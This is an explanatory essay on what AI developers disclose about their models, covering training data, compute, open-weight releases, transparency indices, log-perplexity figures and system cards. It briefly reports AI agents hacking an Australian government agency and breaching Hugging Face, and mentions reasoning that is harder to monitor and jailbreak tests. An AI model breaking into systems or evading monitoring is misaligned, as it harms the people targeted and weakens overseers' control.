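# What AI Developers Disclose About Their Models to Outside Researchers and the Public

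## What there is to disclose and who can be told

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build large models that write text and code, produce images and carry out tasks on a computer. They know a lot about these models that nobody else does, such as which data went into training, how much computing power it took and which tests an early version failed. Disclosure means giving this kind of technical information to someone outside the company, whether the public, a few chosen researchers, a customer or a regulator. The developer decides how much to disclose, within the limits of the law.

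A model consists of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers it learned in training, and the code that runs them. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will do by examining its weights, so most of what an outsider might want to know concerns how the developer produced them and how the model behaved when people tried it.

### From raw data to a product in use

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 contributing experts, describes model development as a series of stages that overlap in practice. The company accumulates information from the start.

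Staff and contractors first gather text, images and sound from the internet and elsewhere, then clean the data, remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. By the end, the developer knows where the material came from, whether it had a licence to use the material, what the filters removed and how large a share each source has in the final mix. These details matter because a model's behaviour depends heavily on its data. In work that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers kept models from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge by filtering the training data.

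Engineers also choose the network's architecture, meaning how many layers and weights (also called parameters) it has and how information passes from one layer to the next. Most leading models are variants of one design, the transformer, so the informative details are a model's size and how it differs from the standard transformer.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from an enormous body of text. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces figures for training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations) and energy use, a list of settings, a record of how the prediction error fell, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model the developer saved along the way.

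A pretrained model can continue a passage of text but is not much of an assistant until it goes through post-training. In this stage, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, rewards it for answers that human raters prefer, or rewards it automatically for correct mathematics and working code. The developer can disclose the examples, the instructions to the raters and the rules for the rewards. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, so a developer who described only pretraining would leave out more today than in 2020.

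Throughout this process, developers test their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses. Outsiders usually see the scores but not the exact prompts, the number of attempts, the tools the model had, or the failures that staff fixed before anyone else could encounter them.

The developer may then use the finished model internally, before a public release or without one. Only the developer knows what permissions its staff gave the model and what went wrong, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. For a public release, the developer adds filters, a chat window and web access, and decides whether people can download the weights or only send requests to its servers. After that, it monitors how people use and misuse the product, which incidents occur and what each update changes.

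### Three choices

A developer that discloses any of this chooses what to tell, whom to tell, and whether to do so before release, at release or after an incident. Four common kinds of disclosure differ considerably in these choices.

| Example | What outsiders get | Who gets it | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable model | The weights, with whatever documents the developer adds | Anyone | At release |
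| System card | Test results, known risks, safeguards | Anyone | At release |
| Confidential regulatory filing | What the law asks for, such as a risk assessment or an incident report | A regulator | Before release, or after an incident |
| Outside evaluator's report | Findings from the evaluator's own tests | The developer, and the public if the terms allow | Before release, at release or after an incident |

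An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Anyone can run it, examine its internals and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer can still release the weights without disclosing what data the model was trained on. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report on its tests, risks and safeguards. It gives readers the developer's account of the model but does not include the model itself.

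A filing may contain far more than a system card without informing the public, because only the regulator reads it. Bengio and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, as examples of laws that require developers to share some information about risks.

An evaluator's report involves two disclosures. First the developer lets an outside evaluator test the model, perhaps sharing details that no customer sees. Then the evaluator tells others what it found, if the developer's terms permit. A reader who sees only those findings cannot easily tell how much of the first disclosure went into them.

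What recipients can do with information depends on when they get it. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability before release can argue for a delay, while someone who reads about it on launch day can at most decide not to use the product. After an incident, the public account may come from someone other than the developer. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced at the United Nations that an OpenAI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) had hacked into an Australian government agency in June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. The same month, a UN scientific panel reported that agents, including OpenAI's, had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

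### Openness, explanation and accountability

An openly released model is not necessarily well documented. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offer their leading models for download, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave them an average of 30 points out of 100 for what they disclose. OpenAI, by contrast, never released the weights of GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, but published a detailed account of how it built the model.

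Explainability is a separate matter. A person whom a bank turned down on a model's advice wants to know why the model gave that answer, but often the developer doesn't know either. What a model has learned is spread across billions or trillions of weights, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Bengio and colleagues warn that the available techniques rest on large simplifications and can mislead. A company could therefore publish every document it owns and still be unable to explain one refusal, or explain that refusal decently without disclosing any of its training data.

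Accountability means that someone has to answer for a decision and bear the consequences if it was bad. Disclosure supplies evidence for this but does not by itself hold anyone to account. Many developers now publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its framework, but Bengio and colleagues found no standard external audit of whether companies keep to their frameworks, and they cite a study in which companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. Accountability still needs disclosure, because it is hard to trace a harm to a design choice when the company has not made its risk management public.

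### From the GPT-3 paper to the GPT-4 report

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to encourage its researchers to share papers, blog posts and code, as Vice recalled in its coverage of GPT-4. It largely kept that promise for its first few years, apart from the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. Parts of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describe in detail how the model was made. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld nearly all the same kinds of detail and announced this in one sentence.

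| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion weights | Withheld |
| Architecture | 96 layers, with the layer widths and the attention pattern | A transformer; no further detail |
| Hardware | V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Training compute | About 3.14 × 10²³ operations | Withheld |
| Data | Five sources, with token counts and shares | Public and licensed data; no further detail |
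| Training method | Batch sizes and learning rates for eight model sizes | Next-token prediction, then human feedback; no further detail |

The data entry for GPT-3 shows how much detail such a table can contain. Filtered web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, made up 410 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens but only 60% of the training mix, because OpenAI thought other sources were better. Training used less than half of the Common Crawl text and went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. OpenAI also disclosed that a bug in the filter meant to remove test questions from the training data had left some in, and that retraining would have cost too much. Readers could therefore discount the scores that the bug might have inflated.

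Even the 2020 paper did not fully disclose its sources. It lists two of the five only as "Books1" and "Books2", with a note that they are collections of books from the internet, and does not identify the books.

Outsiders could still use the published figures to check the reported compute and compare models. Training a model of this type takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens give 3.15 × 10²³ operations, very close to the figure in the table. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3's weights, tokens and compute beside those of LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, other language models of the period. In that list, the largest PaLM model took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 does not give the figures needed to add that model to the list.

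In that report, OpenAI described GPT-4's results at length, including a simulated bar exam on which it scored around the top 10% of test takers, and appended a long system card on risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks. But it withheld how it had achieved those results. For example, one graph was meant to show that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's final error from much smaller training runs. OpenAI fitted a curve to those runs, L(C) = aC^b + c, in which L is the error, C is the training compute and a, b and c are constants. The smaller runs had used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and the prediction was very close. But the graph gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, and OpenAI measured the error on its internal code, which no outsider has, so readers cannot repeat the method.

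Unlike the GPT-3 paper, the GPT-4 report didn't state the model's size, so readers had to guess. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tried to infer the size from that graph. The answer implied about 28 trillion tokens of training text, 20 times the largest dataset anyone had reported at the time.

OpenAI gave two reasons for its silence, the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. It also promised further details to unnamed third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these reasons against the scientific value of openness. *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, by James Vincent in The Verge, quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models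 grew more powerful. He said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He acknowledged that outsiders who study a model help to make it safer, and OpenAI had given some academic institutions access for that purpose.

The reception was mostly hostile. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Vice that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, a data company, argued that users need to know what went into a model to judge where it will fail. He would not, for example, trust a self-driving car that had never trained on snow. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, objected to the name "technical report". Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech thought OpenAI was withholding details to protect its place in the market, and Schmidt suspected that it also wanted to avoid copyright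 suits. When Vincent asked about copyright, Sutskever replied that training data is technology and that the company withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in that data.

The complaint about verification is the stronger of the two, because it holds whatever OpenAI's motives were. The suspicion about copyright is unproven, although Sutskever's silence did not weaken it. Jess Whittlestone, who led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but that the decision should not be left to an individual company.

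OpenAI did not return to the research paper as its standard form of disclosure. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) followed the company's documentation across the series and found it scattered over system cards, product pages and release notes, with less technical detail even as use of the models grew. The product had also changed. GPT-5 consists of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them, so a full description of any single model would no longer describe the product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry, that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on openness about how its technology works, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

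### The position in 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) says that companies usually limit what they share about their training data, including how they acquired and processed it. It gives legitimate reasons for this, such as intellectual property, competition and model security, but adds that withholding this information can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Outsiders cannot tell from the lack of disclosure alone which explanation applies.

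Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a sceptic can't easily repeat the experiment, as is possible in many sciences. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, so even a researcher who tests every public product will miss the most advanced systems.

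By contrast, developers now disclose more about risk. They commonly publish results from pre-release tests in system cards, and 12 companies issued or updated safety frameworks in 2025. At least 20 developers have filed public reports on their risk management under a voluntary G7 scheme. Yet Bengio and colleagues find that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for emerging risks and how well the safeguards work.

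## What developers publish about how a model was built

A developer can publish weights, code, training data, compute figures and training results in almost any combination, and outsiders can do different things with each.

### Weights and code

Developers that release a model's weights also disclose its size and architecture, even if they publish no description of either. The weights come with a configuration file that gives the number of layers and their widths, because a program needs these to load the weights.

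Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model in private and be sure that the developer has not changed it between tests. Researchers can record what happens inside the network as it produces an answer, or train the model further to see which safeguards remain. They can also read a reasoning model's full chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before its answer), which some companies hide in their commercial products. But researchers can learn little from the weights about how the model was trained. A model sometimes repeats a passage of its training text word for word, and researchers can try to elicit such passages, but failing to elicit a passage does not prove that it was absent from the training data.

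The licence determines what people may do with the files. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Meta attached more conditions to its Llama models, including a requirement that companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask for permission first.

Code for running a finished model is easy to find but usually reveals little about how the model was built. Training code is more informative because it shows details that a paper leaves vague, such as how the program mixes data sources, how it calculates rewards and what it does when the prediction error suddenly jumps. Outsiders can search it for bugs or try the same method on a small model. It is also much rarer. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 95 notable models, 80 of them released without training code. DeepSeek's R1 was among those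 without it. Within days of R1's release, staff at Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to rebuild the missing code and data from DeepSeek's description.

### Training data

A developer can describe its training data, publish instructions for rebuilding the dataset, or publish the dataset itself. A reader can use a description like OpenAI's for GPT-3 to judge which subjects the model has seen a lot of, but a researcher needs the text to look for a particular book, a patient's medical record or questions from a benchmark.

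In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had trained it on parts of that list. Thiel found links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version the following year. Companies' private image collections may have contained similar material, but outsiders could not check them. The case is also an argument against publishing data, because everyone who downloaded the list received links to illegal material.

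For their transparency index, Wan and colleagues ask companies to name the five largest sources of each kind of data, such as licensed text or text generated by other models. They also ask what the companies paid for licences, where their data workers live and how they pay them. They found that companies disclose least about training data, training compute, how people use the models after release and the effects of that use. The EU now requires a public summary of training data, which reveals much less than the data itself would.

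### Compute

A full compute disclosure includes the number of operations, the type and number of chips, how long they ran and how much energy they used. Outsiders can use these figures to compare models, estimate costs and environmental effects, and check whether a developer's numbers agree with each other.

DeepSeek's report on V3, the base model for R1, allows such a check. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per active weight per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly ten times GPT-3's total. DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Dividing the operations by the chip-hours gives around 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, about a third of its rated speed at 16-bit precision. A competent team could achieve that,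 so the numbers are plausible, though the calculation can't show that DeepSeek reported every run.

DeepSeek's estimate of $5.6 million for V3 assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said the estimate excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people quoted it as the cost of developing the model. Wan and colleagues avoid this confusion by asking separately about the final run and about all the compute used to build the model, including experiments.

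Developers sometimes disclose only an upper limit on training compute. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. That limit, about 300 times GPT-3's training compute, rules out some guesses about Claude but doesn't help anyone compare two Claude models.

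### Training results

Developers can also publish records of a training run, including checkpoints and failed experiments. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to find out when an ability appeared and which data the model had just seen, which they cannot learn from the finished weights. Records of failed experiments save other laboratories money, which also makes them valuable to competitors.

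### Open-weight, open-source and fully open

The term "open-weight" describes only what people can download. "Open-source" is an older and more disputed term. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what OSI calls "data information".

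The Open Source Initiative asks developers for "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not have to include the data itself. The developer has to list the public data and the data that others can buy, explain where to get both, and describe any data it cannot share, including how it selected and filtered it.

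Critics, including Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, argued that this eroded the meaning of "open source". Programmers who receive open-source software get everything its authors worked from, but people who receive a model without its data can't fully study or rebuild it. OSI replied that some data, such as medical records, cannot lawfully be shared, and that copyright rules differ between countries. It said that requiring all the data would keep open-source AI a niche. Meta, which had been calling its Llama models open source although they did not meet OSI's terms, objected that no single definition existed.

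Kuhn's side has the better argument about studying a model, because a researcher with a substantially equivalent dataset can train a similar model but cannot find out whether the original was trained on a certain page. OSI has a point too, because under the critics' rule a hospital that published everything except its patients' records would get no more credit than a company that published only weights. The term "fully open" avoids some of this dispute. It describes a model released with its weights, training code and training data, or enough of them to repeat the training.

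Four well-known releases from 2025 illustrate the difference.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Apertus | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complete training code | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Description | Description | Public sources and scripts to rebuild the dataset | The dataset |
| Checkpoints from during training | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Category | Open-weight | Open-weight | Fully open | Fully open |

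DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models fail OSI's test on code and data, though their licences are permissive enough to pass any test based only on what users may do with the models. Alibaba disclosed that it trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, including text generated by earlier Qwen models, but nobody could assemble an equivalent dataset from that information.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the text used in each stage of training its model Olmo, along with the code and checkpoints. Its tool OlmoTrace finds passages in the training data that match an answer from the model word for word. A user who gets a wrong date from Olmo can check whether a web page in the training data has the same error, which users of R1 cannot do. A match doesn't prove that the model got its answer from that page.

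Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They left websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling out of the training data, including older copies of those sites. Outsiders can rebuild the training set by running the team's scripts on public collections. This is enough for Apertus to count as fully open, although rebuilding the set depends on the collections staying online.

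Both projects are much smaller than the leading commercial efforts. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and the largest Apertus model has 70 billion. Both projects show that a team can publish everything and still produce a useful model, but neither team had a commercial lead to protect.

### What peer review added to DeepSeek-R1

Most developers publish their technical reports themselves, so nobody outside the company can require them to add missing details. DeepSeek submitted its R1 paper to *Nature*, where eight outside experts reviewed it, including Subbarao Kambhampati, who had objected to OpenAI calling its GPT-4 document a "technical report". *Nature* published the paper in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, along with the reviewers' comments and DeepSeek's replies.

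In the published version, DeepSeek described its post-training data more fully than in the January preprint and added safety tests that compare R1 with other models. The reviewers had worried that R1's training data might have included benchmark questions, so DeepSeek explained how it had filtered them out and reported results on tests released after the model. It also toned down language that made the model sound human.

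DeepSeek also reported that the reasoning training took 147,000 H800 GPU hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, on top of the earlier cost of V3. R1-Zero, a trial version that learned to reason from automatic rewards alone, used 101,000 of those hours.

DeepSeek also addressed a suspicion that it had copied OpenAI's models by training on their answers. It denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers that OpenAI's models had written. The reviewers could not confirm the denial, because they judged a manuscript and did not inspect DeepSeek's servers or repeat the training run. DeepSeek still did not publish its full dataset or its internal training software. But the review did require DeepSeek to answer questions from people with no stake in the company before publication.

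### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published since 2023, is the main source for comparing disclosure across companies. A foundation model is a large model that serves many purposes. The 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, uses 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, compute and other resources used to build a company's flagship model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use after release. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information.

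The team asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices and scored 13, seven of which had done so. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers collected public information themselves, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Companies can discuss their scores with the team and publish more information before the results are final, so companies that make an effort score better, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

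Every indicator counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use as for describing its data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. Two companies with equal scores may therefore differ a lot in how much they have told researchers who want to understand their models.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page from the Stanford centre behind the project, the five open-weight developers did better on average than the eight others, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, averaged 81, while DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored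 zero on the four indicators that cover basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture.

The 17-point fall is hard to interpret because the team changed the indicators, made several of them harder to meet, and scored a different set of companies. Six companies appear in all three editions.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
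| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

These six lost 11 points on average between 2024 and 2025, so at least a third of the headline fall seems to come from the change of companies. Some of the most open developers of 2024 were missing from the 2025 edition, and several secretive companies had joined. The change seems to explain more of the fall if one counts all nine companies that the team scored in both years, because their average fell by only about six points. Among those nine, Mistral, a French developer, lost 37 points, but IBM gained 31 and the enterprise software company Writer gained 16.

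The fall was also uneven among the six. Meta and OpenAI account for 43 of the 65 points that the group lost, while the other four lost between two and nine points each. Stricter indicators could explain those smaller losses, but they are a poor explanation for Meta's 29 points, because Amazon faced the same indicators and lost two. A lack of cooperation doesn't explain Meta's and OpenAI's scores either, since both submitted their own reports in both years. They went from the two most transparent of the six in 2023 to the two least transparent in 2025, which looks like a real retreat.

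Some companies have also started disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, along with figures for energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025, it disclosed none of these for its new flagship model.

The high 2024 scores should also be discounted somewhat, because that was the first year the team asked companies to write reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. According to Stanford CRFM, 30% of the companies the team contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. This evidence suggests that a few influential companies became much less transparent and that companies in general became less willing to answer questions, but it does not show that the typical developer became a third less transparent in a year.

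### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed how well the company's pretrained models predict text they have not seen, a measurement that leading companies rarely share. He wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not cross them until they could monitor their models better.

For a test text of N tokens, log-perplexity is

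L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token after seeing the first, and so on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. Perplexity itself is e^L. It is roughly the number of equally likely options among which the model is choosing at each step.

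GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, these correspond to perplexities of 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14. The typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. These differences multiply over a long text. The model at 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 does, because the gap of 0.15 per token adds up to 15 over 100 tokens, and e¹⁵ is about 3.3 million.

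Pachocki connects the numbers with what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use a chain of thought productively. He reports that after OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value, so the measure is of limited use for forecasting particular dangers.

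The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) immediately noticed that the value had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models had improved enormously in that time, so he concluded that nearly all the progress had come from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Outsiders could not have learned this by comparing the products alone.

The curve then fell much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They left out of the fit an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had included in the graph.

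The cause is less clear. AI systems may have begun to speed up AI research. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research and a backlog of computing power within a few months. OpenAI's own account is closer to gw's. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company says in a footnote that the acceleration came mainly from long-term investment in research and compute and only partly from automation. The simpler explanation seems the better guess for now. If OpenAI had also published each model's training compute, outsiders could have tested this explanation by calculating how much of the drop the extra compute would predict.

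The shape of the curve may be unreliable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small, though Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the pattern. He also mentioned a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and the model averages 0.90 per token, for a total of 270. If another model predicts the whole file equally well but its tokenizer produces only 250 tokens, it scores 270 / 250 = 1.08 and looks much worse. Companies could avoid this by dividing the total by the number of bytes in the file, which does not depend on the tokenizer. Dividing that result by ln 2 gives bits per byte.

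They would still need the same test text. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, as it did for the GPT-4 report. A model trained mostly on code should do well on that test even if it is mediocre at everything else. Pachocki admits that code is also a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-3. Because results vary with the kind of text, *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) uses a test built from 546 separate domains instead of a single body of text.

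So far only Microsoft has published a directly comparable figure. OpenAI let Microsoft use the test set, and Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model, which has the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models, scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, placed the model near the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve on 4 December, although Mowshowitz had thought securities law might keep the newly public company from replying before 14 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents that curve and shows Anthropic's models and OpenAI's in separate charts.

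Even a perfect comparison would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how low the score can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach 0. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code would have removed nearly half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.6, but about a quarter if it were 0.3. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki lists this uncertainty among the measure's weaknesses and expects small gains to matter more as models approach the lowest possible score.

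Kaplan calls log-perplexity an excellent research tool but points out that it ignores post-training. In his comparison of OpenAI models, which IT之家 reported, GPT-4o and o1 both had a log-perplexity of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's version of a general ability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, log-perplexity of 0.876 but an ability score of only 137. A limit based on log-perplexity alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

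## What developers publish about tests, risks and incidents

A measure such as log-perplexity shows outsiders how well a model predicts text, but hardly anything about whether the model will help someone plan a crime or carry on after its user tells it to stop. Outsiders depend mainly on developers' reports of their own tests to learn about such behavior. These reports were meant to fit on a page or two in 2019, but some now run to hundreds of pages.

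### From model cards to risk reports

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) that developers attach a short document, called a model card, to each model they release. Developers would use it to list the uses they intend and advise against, describe the training and test data, and report how well the model works for different groups of people. One of the paper's examples is a program that detects smiles in photographs. When it reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a difference that an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

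This format suited models with a single use. A chatbot has no short list of intended uses, and its behaviour depends partly on the filters and tools around it, so OpenAI and others began writing system cards, which cover the safeguards as well as the model. Developers still use the terms inconsistently. Google still publishes "model cards", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 was published with the wrong term on page 13, which the company soon corrected.

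Companies write safety frameworks before the model exists, so outsiders can judge a framework only by how firmly it commits the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is severe for a young industry, but a company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

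Stelling and colleagues also warned that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could let them all relax their standards together. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had the highest score, rewrote its framework and dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Meta, by contrast, published a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), though the institute still wanted measurable thresholds and a way to audit them.

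Anthropic's new framework also relies on risk reports. Developers use a system card mostly to report tests of one model, and a risk report to argue how much danger their models pose and why their precautions are sufficient. Readers may need both. For example, in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic says the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is low, and refers readers to its August Risk Report for the reasons.

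Google split its disclosures for Gemini 4 Argon between a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the length but often could not tell what the scores meant. He also found that Google varied which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always won.

### The GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, the day the company began to release the model. It opens with a log of the several revisions OpenAI has made since. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model reliable. On 22 September, it replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, after discovering that staff had run the test with the wrong settings. OpenAI is right to date these changes, but people who read only the launch-day version still have the wrong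 health scores.

Five of the summary's seven points describe improvements. The other two are that Astra has reached the level of hacking ability OpenAI calls Critical and that its reasoning has become harder to monitor.

OpenAI's section on data and training gives almost no evidence for its claims. OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets", which it filtered partly to reduce personal information, and then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. It names no data sources and gives no quantities. Judging by the table of contents, the section is about a page long, while the chapter on monitoring the model's reasoning is more than 25 pages.

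OpenAI describes internal deployment at greater length but still gives no figures. It lists encrypted checkpoints, tighter access, and a monitoring system that alerts people who can stop a task. It also says it paused work that did not comply with the new rules, but not how much or for how long.

The first test results are in the chapter on model safety. OpenAI put together difficult conversations, based on real use, that its existing models had handled badly, and measured how often Astra's responses followed OpenAI's rules. It switched off the filters that protect ordinary users, so the error rates are higher than users would see in practice. Readers can compare Astra with the older models in the same table, but OpenAI warns against using scores from earlier cards, because the tests and graders have changed. Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful requests that included images,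 but OpenAI reports that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes that Astra did as well or better on all the safety tests.

The tests of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) are more convincing. Half of the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, and the results have confidence intervals. In a second test, the attacker could adapt over several turns, and Astra passed only if it resisted all n attempts. This is much harder than doing well on average, because a model that resists each attempt with 99% probability would resist 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time.

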